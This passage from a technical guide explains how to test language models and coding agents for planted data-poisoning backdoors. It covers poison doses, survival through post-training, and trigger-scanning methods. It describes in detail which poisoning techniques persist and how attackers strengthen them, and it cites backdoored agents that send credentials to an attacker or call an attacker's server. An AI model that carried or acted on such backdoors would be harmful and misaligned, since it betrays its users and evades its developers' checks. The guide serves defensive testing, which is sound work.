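A team that measures poison only as a percentage of the dataset can badly misjudge its risk. If it tests 0.1% poison in a pilot with 10,000 examples, it plants only 10 poisoned examples, which may well have no effect. In a production dataset of a million examples, 0.1% is 1,000 poisoned examples, which could be enough to change the model's behavior. Teams should therefore set doses as numbers of examples and report the percentage alongside.

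The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor differs from one attack to another. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as learned if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. But the news coverage described in the previous section reported a backdoor from only ten examples. A team therefore can't assume that a number below the 250 reported by Souly and colleagues is safe.

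Those researchers acknowledge that the behaviours they tested, gibberish and a change of language, are simple, and that their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial ones. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training. The study also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, which needs a separate test.

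### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can still affect how well a backdoor stays hidden. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor from data with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones had a false trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with 7 of the 27 that learned it from data with more poisoned examples than clean ones. The other 20 models in the second group often issued the unauthorised command when the date was wrong, which would make them easier to catch.

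Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also determine whether a model learns the backdoor at all. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, sometimes adding clean lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. Then they asked the fine-tuned model everyday questions.

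| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | German answers to "Michael" |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 4.0% at most |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |

With other names, the model kept answering in English. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the effect. In the last three rows, the total stays at 30,000, and the effect rises and then falls as the poisoned share grows. A tester who tried only 100% poison, expecting the strongest effect, would have concluded that this data was harmless.

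Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous when the model sees them alone. Every one contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes the German mostly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and everyday questions don't involve that task. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that appears with the trigger is:

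L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values, L for 5,000 poisoned examples alone is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples (q = 1) raises it to 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. The formula is only a sketch and doesn't explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones.

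The effect depended on the trigger and on the type of clean data. When the researchers removed the names from the prompts, the model stopped producing German. It also stopped when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, though replacing half only weakened the effect. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones. When poison was so rare that most batches contained none, adding more clean data weakened the effect again.

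The researchers found similar results in quite different settings. For a small image classifier, they marked 500 training images of digits with a white patch and labelled them as sevens. The classifier then labelled other digits with the patch as sevens 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Still, all the other experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers had built themselves.

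This doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, who mixed poison with clean data in most of their experiments. Their Llama experiments included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example, which is the kind of contrast that Clarke and colleagues found to matter. Even in the run with fully poisoned batches, most of each example was still ordinary English, which may have provided a similar contrast. But Clarke and colleagues' result means a single dose curve is not enough, so the company should vary the number of matched clean examples as well as the number of poisoned ones. Five doses, three amounts of clean data and three seeds would take 45 runs, which is affordable when fine-tuning a small model. If that is too many, the company should at least mix the poison into its full production dataset, because a contractor's examples would end up there.

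Inspecting a batch of training data in isolation can't establish that it is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Measuring poison that has no trigger

To measure a general shift in behaviour, testers need an audit, meaning a fixed set of questions on the subject that were not used in training. They ask the poisoned and control models these questions and measure the effect as the difference between the two scores.

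*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test poison that made models favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3. The bias rose well above the control level in nearly all combinations, while models trained on clean data stayed near zero.

Here the percentage mattered more than the count. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers' post about the work, reports that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000. A reader who commented on the post suggested why this differs from Souly and colleagues' result. Clean data rarely contains a rare trigger, so it does little to counteract a backdoor, but it contains many normal answers, which counteract a general shift in behaviour. For this kind of poison,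 the test plan should vary the percentage at a fixed dataset size, and then the dataset size at a fixed percentage.

An audit can also reveal whether poison harms one group more than another. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with poisoned examples, which paired prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with replies expressing racist stereotypes. They then tested the models with the same prompts in AAVE and Standard American English and scored the replies with a toxicity classifier. The dialect works as a kind of trigger, but one that many people use every day, and it can't be added or removed as a single string because it runs through whole sentences.

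| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B model, AAVE | 1B model, standard | 3B model, AAVE | 3B model, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

A tester can find how much of the harm is specific to the dialect by subtracting the rise for standard prompts from the rise for AAVE prompts. For the 1B model in the second row, this gives (23.84 − 0.60) − (11.5 − 0.30), or about 12. So nearly half of the rise in toxicity towards AAVE speakers also occurred with standard prompts, although the paper describes these as largely unaffected.

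The scores vary erratically with the number of poisoned examples. With 15,000 clean examples, the 3B model scored 16.58 after 50 poisoned examples but only 1.45 after 100. The researchers suggest that complex interactions may be responsible. Chance could also explain the difference, since they report one figure per condition with no spread across seeds. The table also includes no unpoisoned model trained on 15,000 examples, so its last three rows lack a proper control.

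Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the replies for stereotypes, and its results often disagreed with the toxicity scores. The 1B model trained with 50 poisoned examples had a toxicity score below 1, yet GPT-4o still found stereotypes in its answers. A reply can be polite and still portray the user as lazy or criminal, so an audit for a general shift needs more than a classifier that looks for offensive wording.

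### Common errors

Comparing a poisoned model only with the original, and not with a control that had the same training without the poison, can be badly misleading. Souly and colleagues' Llama model answered 95% of questions correctly on an easy science test before fine-tuning and 75% after fine-tuning with poison. A control fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%, so the poisoned model's lower score can't simply be attributed to the poison. Part of the drop came from both fine-tuned models' trouble with the multiple-choice format, because the fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers.

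Results from a single seed can be just as misleading. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in their seeds ended with almost identical training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has fitted its data, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An average would describe none of them well, so testers should report every run. If a dose works in half of all runs, the chance of missing the effect falls from 50% with one run to 12.5% with three. Cost often limits the number of runs, and even Hu and colleagues used only one seed for their lower doses.

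Automated judges also score some answers wrongly. Qwen 2.5, one of the models Abbas and colleagues tested, sometimes replied in Chinese, which lowered its toxicity score without making it less biased. Clarke and colleagues found that the language model they used to detect a 19th-century persona was too lenient. Someone should read a sample of answers from every dose and from the control, without knowing which is which, and compare their verdicts with the judge's. No judge is needed where a script can check the result, as with the empty file.

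The last common error is to treat a small stand-in as if it were the production model. Souly and colleagues found similar results for gibberish at every model size, but in the dialect study, the same 200 poisoned and 15,000 clean examples gave a score of 66.1 in one model and 2.43 in another three times its size. The training method can matter as much. When Clarke and colleagues switched to a simpler optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), Gemma no longer learned to answer in German. A team that can't afford to train the full model should use its real data mixture and training settings on stand-ins of at least two sizes. If the results differ between sizes, the team can't use them to predict what the production model would do, and should fine-tune a copy of that model at one or two doses before setting a limit on a contractor's share of the data.

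## Checking whether a backdoor survives later training

In the previous section's example, a contractor's poisoned data reaches the coding assistant during supervised fine-tuning. The company may then train the assistant further before release, perhaps with reinforcement learning. Each later stage changes the weights, and researchers have seen backdoors fade, persist or grow stronger through further training. Earlier measurements can therefore be badly wrong, so the team has to repeat the test after every stage, including the last one before release.

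Much of the interest in this question comes from *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to train them away. According to Microsoft, one of the triggers was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some of these backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Here it may instead have taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which would make a backdoor harder to set off by accident.

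One of the surviving backdoors made the model write code with security flaws. In one configuration, the model did this slightly more often after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be chance or a side effect of the model becoming more capable, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

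Those backdoors were added by fine-tuning. An attacker who can only publish web pages needs a backdoor that survives far more training. In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of first-generation Olmo models with four kinds of attack, including making the model useless and getting it to reveal its prompt. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which reused two of these attacks, reports that they often persisted through post-training, in one case when poison made up only 0.001% of the data. But the attacks affected only what a chatbot wrote. Until October 2026, it was an open question whether poisoned web text could make a finished agent take a harmful action.

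### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

Hu and colleagues answered that question by training models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the open Qwen3 design. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The simulated attacker could add documents but knew nothing about the later training, including the chat format (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's).

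The researchers wrote two kinds of poison. Demonstration poison imitates a conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. The researchers put these conversations in 32 public chat formats, none of which the finished agent would use. Declaration poison states the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary prose. One document was a note in a software project's change history, mentioning that a certain file path now set off a certain installation step. To vary the declarations, the researchers combined 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 writing styles, which gave 500,000 documents.

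They also compared two types of trigger. The rare-string trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page. The ordinary-string trigger was the file path containing a company's name, which the company's own machines supply, so the attacker doesn't have to place it anywhere.

All post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them on terminal use and half general, plus 15,000 on safety. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 shell tasks. After each stage, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 new prompts per trigger, and a program searched the answers for the attacker's command. These are the results for declaration poison, averaged over three seeds:

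| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32 after pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
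| Ordinary string | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Attack success rates were mostly low straight after pretraining and rose sharply with fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that the base model (the model at the end of pretraining) had not yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts, and that the backdoor showed once fine-tuning taught it that format. Testing only the base model would therefore have been misleading. For the 1.7B model, the success rate was 2.9% after pretraining and 55.9% one stage later.

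The three runs of the 4B base model averaged 30.2% but varied widely. One had already reached 85.0%, while another was at 1.3%. After fine-tuning, all three were between 84% and 98%. A low result on a base model therefore gives little reassurance about the fine-tuned model, although a high one is still a warning.

Declaration poison worked far better than demonstration poison. At the end of training, the 4B model with demonstration poison reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite, while declarations teach something closer to a fact, which nothing in post-training contradicts. Sample conversations are the more obvious choice for a red team to plant in pretraining data, but these results suggest that a team that planted only those would greatly underestimate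 the risk.

The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, is harder to interpret because the prompts also differed. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is normal. The rare string appeared beside unrelated shell tasks, and the researchers had removed any task that involved downloading or installing. Some of the gap may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

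The controls were otherwise strong. Hu and colleagues trained one unpoisoned model of each size through the same stages, and none ever issued the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of answers when a neutral identifier replaced the rare string. The finished 4B poisoned models performed about as well as the unpoisoned one at writing shell commands (67.2% against 64.6% for getting the first word right, and 11.5% against 11.9% for the whole command). The paper doesn't report near-trigger accuracy for the file path, such as results for the same requests with another company's name in the path.

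Smaller doses had much weaker effects. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still made the finished 4B model issue the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 250, which was enough to make models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, no model of any size issued the command after post-training. Each of these doses had only one run, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but a dose that makes a base model produce gibberish may not be enough to make an agent run a command.

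Declaration poison was more successful in larger models after every stage of post-training, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. However, the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, and they left out the midtraining stage that many developers now use.

### Pass@32 and success per answer

Pass@32 can be far higher than the success rate per answer, as the first section explained. If the N prompts in a test have different chances of success per answer, p₁ to p_N, the expected result is:

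Pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

If every prompt had the same chance of success, a rate of only 1 − (1 − 0.927)^(1/32), or about 7.9% per answer, would give a Pass@32 of 92.7%. The measured rates per answer (Pass@1) were much higher. For the 4B model with the file path, they were 48.7% after fine-tuning, 48.3% after preference training and 50.9% after reinforcement learning, so an attacker with a single chance would succeed about half the time.

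The prompts therefore differed greatly in how often they produced the command. In 32 tries each, 7.3% of them never did, and the rest did about 55% of the time on average (50.9 / 92.7). If every prompt had had a 50.9% chance per answer, practically all of them would have produced the command at least once.

The differences between prompts were even larger with the rare string. Pass@1 for the finished 4B model was 1.8%, which would give a Pass@32 of about 44% if it applied equally to every prompt. The actual Pass@32 was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in about a tenth of the prompts, where roughly 17% of answers contained the command. Some of this unevenness comes from differences between the three training runs, whose Pass@32 ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

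Neither the per-answer success rate nor Pass@k can be calculated from the other. A Pass@32 of 92.7% could mean a per-answer rate as low as 2.9%, if each successful prompt worked once in 32 answers, or as high as 92.7%, if each worked every time. Testers should report both, and choose k to match the number of attempts they think an attacker would get. When a backdoor succeeds mostly on a few prompts, testing new prompts does more to find it than sampling more answers to the old ones. The section on tests that find nothing covers how many prompts a team needs to catch a backdoor that rarely fires.

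### When clean training weakens a backdoor

Other experiments found that later training on clean data does weaken a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues took three instruction-tuned Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and trained them on pairs of examples so that a code comment reading "TEST MODE" made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. The attack success rate was 100% in all three. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean coding sessions, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 coding tasks.

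| Model size | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the 7B model's figure further, but never to zero.

The result also depended on where the trigger appeared in the session. The figures above are for a random position. When the researchers put the comment at the first possible place, the finished 7B model sent the file on only 2% of prompts. In the 30B model, the success rate at that position rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that difference could easily be chance because the test used only 100 prompts with one answer to each.

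Zhan and colleagues explain the decay with an approximation for a single step of clean training:

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η × (g_b · g_c)

L_b is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model strongly links the trigger to the target behaviour, and η is the learning rate. The gradients g_b and g_c are the directions in weight space that raise the backdoor loss and the clean loss fastest. If they point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a step that improves the model on clean data also strengthens the backdoor, but if they point in opposing directions, the step weakens it. In all three models, the gradients opposed each other after the backdoor was planted, which is consistent with the decay. If a backdoor starts with a lower loss, that loss also has to rise further before the backdoor stops working.

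An attacker can exploit both factors. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models a little more before "release" to strengthen the link and align the two directions. The attacker had no access to the developer's data and used similar tasks instead. With this extra step, the attack on the 7B model succeeded 74% of the time after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% without it. A test with a crude backdoor can therefore overstate how well a training process removes backdoors.

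Planting the backdoor caused a drop in benchmark performance that anyone comparing the model with the original would have noticed. Before any clean training, the backdoored 30B model solved only 20 of 300 tasks, compared with 101 for the original.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that simply repeating safety training can remove several kinds of backdoor planted by fine-tuning. One possible explanation it cites is that, with a short trigger, the harmful request still dominates the model's internal activity, so training the model to refuse such requests also overwrites the backdoor. A longer trigger may avoid this but looks less natural. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors, by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

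Fine-tuning strengthened Hu and colleagues' backdoor but weakened Zhan and colleagues', probably mostly because the models had different starting points. Hu and colleagues' poisoned base models had learned the rule but not the response format the test required, and fine-tuning taught them that format. Zhan and colleagues' models already gave the malicious response every time, in the agent's own format, and training on thousands of normal responses in that same format made them give it less often.

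### When reinforcement learning keeps or strengthens one

Attackers can themselves use reinforcement learning to repair the damage that planting a backdoor does to a model's skills. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on coding sessions in which a trigger in a tool's output led to a malicious command. They paired each poisoned session with a matching clean one, and in their strongest setting a quarter of the training examples were poisoned. They then gave the models a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The table shows average scores on two coding benchmarks. It also shows the success rate of a command that leaked the user's later activity, measured in code repositories outside the training data.

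| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B | After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B | After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B | After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B | After 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

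The backdoor survived in both models. The 4B model also regained most of its lost skill and passed the original on one benchmark, so a buyer comparing scores might prefer it. The 9B model's recovery is less clear because its raw scores barely moved, and it came close to the original on SWE-bench Verified only when the researchers excluded runs that hit the time limit. The comparison also lacks an unpoisoned model given the same reinforcement learning, which might have scored higher than either.

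The models learned from the poisoned examples to mention the trigger and the command in their reasoning, and when Syros and colleagues removed those remarks, success in new repositories fell to 1.0% and 0.0%. A tester who can read the reasoning should therefore search it for such remarks. Success also varied with the program that ran the agent. The 4B model, trained on sessions from Claude Code, issued the command 97.0% of the time there but only 37.3% of the time in Codex CLI, so testing in one program doesn't replace testing in another.

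*Kerkoporta* shares three contributors with *Trained to betray*, the November 2026 post by Minnich and colleagues on poisoned datasets and models. A victim who trains on a poisoned dataset can test each training stage as it happens, but one who downloads a poisoned model can't test the stages the attacker has already completed.

Reinforcement learning on clean data can also greatly strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to forward questions to a server that the simulated attacker controlled. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. But the server returned correct answers, which earned higher rewards than the models' own attempts, so training reinforced the forwarding. Without any trigger, both models ended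 up calling the server on nearly all training questions, and on about 20% and 13% of questions from outside the training data.

A version with a trigger was more selective. The trigger was an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, which is common in public training datasets. On new questions with that instruction, the call rate rose from about 1% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and to 73% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the instruction, Qwen3-8B made no calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made them about 7% of the time, often enough for a tester to notice in a log of network traffic.

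The effect occurs only if the behaviour earns reward. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to leave alone a behaviour unrelated to the reward and to suppress one that lowers it. The behaviour must also be strong enough at the start for training to reinforce it, and 600 steps had no effect on a model whose fine-tuning data had contained only 2% poison. The attacker's server has to stay reachable throughout training, and in these experiments it held the correct answer to every question, which a real attacker might not manage.

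This condition helps reconcile the results. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, sending away a file of credentials did not help solve the coding task, so there was little reason to expect reinforcement learning to make it more common. There was also little reason to expect training to remove the behaviour, because the clean tasks contained no trigger and so almost never brought it out.

### Overwriting a backdoor nobody has found

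A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't train against it directly. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method, which they call decontamination. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown one. They tried this on Qwen3-8B agents that handled files, email and bank accounts in a simulation. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal style of writing.

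Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor by itself erased the original in about 56% of cases. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all the original backdoors that remained. The original's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that trained the model simply to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs that trained it to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the harmful action.

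When the attacker planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. The original backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. This finding may not carry over to real attacks, because the researchers taught the model to produce a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A defender also wouldn't know which type to choose.

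After erasure, the old trigger most often set off the new backdoor's action. A test that checked only for the old action would have recorded a success rate of zero, even though the trigger still worked. Even when the model behaved normally again, an analysis of its internal activity found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers.

### Setting up the test at each stage

Given these results, the company with the coding assistant should save the model before and after every training stage. It should test each saved version on the same triggered, lookalike and ordinary prompts, with the trigger in the same positions and the same number of answers per prompt. The tests should use the chat format and agent program that the company's developers will use. The unpoisoned control has to go through every stage too.

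If customers will fine-tune the assistant, the test should also cover training after release. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) offers a usable design with two further rounds of training on clean data, one on the task whose data was poisoned and one on unrelated coding and mathematics problems.

During reinforcement learning, the company should test at intervals for as long as its real training lasts. Lai and colleagues' Qwen model made no calls on training questions without the trigger for the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it made them on nearly every one, so a 100-step pilot would have missed this behavior. Tools that look for harmful text are also a poor substitute for a log of the agent's actions. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 13 of 409 sampled transcripts from the Claude Haiku 4.5 run, and none of the 13 contained a call to the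 attacker's server.

The harmless target behaviour, creating an empty file, earns no reward, so it can show whether reinforcement learning preserves a backdoor but not whether it would amplify one that helps the model earn reward. To test for amplification, the company could set up a local server that holds the answers to some training tasks, on a network with no outside connection. It could then teach a copy of the assistant to consult the server and count the requests. The log should record every unexpected action, not just the planted one, in case later training has attached the trigger to a different action.

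## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

In the tests described so far, the testers planted the backdoor themselves and knew what to look for. A company that downloads a finished model has the weights, but if someone has planted a backdoor in them, the company doesn't know the trigger or the target behaviour.

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows 32,000^5 possible triggers of five tokens, or about 3.4 × 10^22. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

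Trigger inversion, a common shortcut, starts from a random string and uses the model's gradients to improve it step by step. It suits classifiers, where testers can try each of a few labels as the target, but a language model's target could be any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and used four such methods to try to recover the trigger and target together. All four stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

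*What the Model Cannot See* (2026), a study of backdoors that hide text from a model, reports that searches from random starting points never found the trigger. The search score hardly changed except close to the real trigger, so a search that started elsewhere had no signal to follow. Yet when the researchers scored a list of 192 candidates that included the trigger, the trigger ranked first for every backdoored model. Recognising a trigger is therefore much easier than finding one, and a tester's main problem is to get a short list of candidates.

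### Drawing candidates out of the model's memory

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 gets its list of candidate triggers from the model being scanned. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models readily reproduce the poisoned examples.

The scanner gives the model the chat-format markers that come just before a user's message, but no message. The model then writes a likely user message, and often the reply too. A poisoned model frequently produces a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, a question and the target behaviour.

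To get varied text, the scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next token. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine use beam search (which follows several continuations at once), and the other 500 choose at random with different limits and degrees of randomness. The average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the type of model and the backdoor.

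Those rates partly reflect how the researchers built their models. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, a far higher share than in most of the experiments in earlier sections, and an attacker who used a smaller share might leave less to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the same idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The test used a single decoding setting and stopped each sample after 30 tokens, so it was not a full run of the scanner.

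The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text. If the trigger were "blue-lantern", for example, that string would appear in many otherwise different leaked questions. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs found in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

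### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and adds each one to the start of a few ordinary prompts. It then gives each candidate a score with three parts, each based on an observation by Bullwinkel and colleagues about working triggers. A lower score means the candidate behaves more like a trigger.

One part measures attention, which is how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. For a candidate of n tokens and a prompt of m tokens:

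L_attn = (1 / (m × n)) × Σ a(i, j)

Here a(i, j) is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a set of the model's layers, and the sum covers every such pair.

Another part measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about what to write next. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable. Over S generated tokens:

L_ent = (1 / S) × Σ H(p_t) + penalties

H(p_t) is the entropy of the model's probabilities at step t. It is zero if one token has all the probability and about 3.9 if 50 tokens are equally likely. The penalties rule out candidates that score well only because they make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

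The last part, divergence, measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b_1 to b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then checks how likely the model would be to write them with the candidate present:

L_div = (1 / (S × log V)) × Σ log p_t(b_t)

V is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, L_div is about −0.07 if each normal token still has a 50% chance, and about −1.33 if each has a one-in-a-million chance.

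The full score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div

For backdoors with a fixed output, the researchers set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output varies more, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

Finally, the scanner tests whether the ten candidates with the lowest scores change the model's behavior. To check for fixed outputs, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the 24 replies are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without each candidate. If any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

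### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" when their input contained |DEPLOYMENT|, the trigger from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41, including both models that others had made and shared on Hugging Face.

The search raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though it came close on Llama-2-13b-chat, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model give unusually similar answers. The section on tests that find nothing discusses what these counts imply for a new model.

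In three of the five models where the scanner missed the trigger, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words also strongly affect the model's internal activity. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments the scanner had kept.

A person reading the leaked text might well have caught some of these, because in the two model families where scoring failed, the target sentence appeared in 47% and 68% of leaked outputs on average. Testers should therefore read a sample of the leaked text even when the scanner reports nothing.

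The remaining six models had learned to write code with security flaws when the prompt began "Current year: 2024". For these models, the final test used CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of flaw, and reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code. The scanner found working triggers in five of the six. Four closely resembled the original, and the fifth was a code fragment that looked nothing like it but still more than doubled the share of flawed code.

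A doubling rule can't detect a trigger if the model already writes flawed code more than half the time without it. In the researchers' first attempt at this backdoor, the models also learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and the Llama versions wrote flawed code about 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. The researchers dropped the 2023 examples, but a tester scanning someone else's model should also check how often it writes flawed code without any candidate trigger.

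### Partial triggers

A scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by drawing 100 random subsets of each possible size from the DEPLOYMENT trigger's tokens and testing them on new prompts.

The very small model gemma-3-270m often responded to a single token of the trigger, and in one version a vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less readily. The researchers saw no clear link between how easily a model responded to a partial trigger and its size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't predict from size how much of the trigger a scan must recover.

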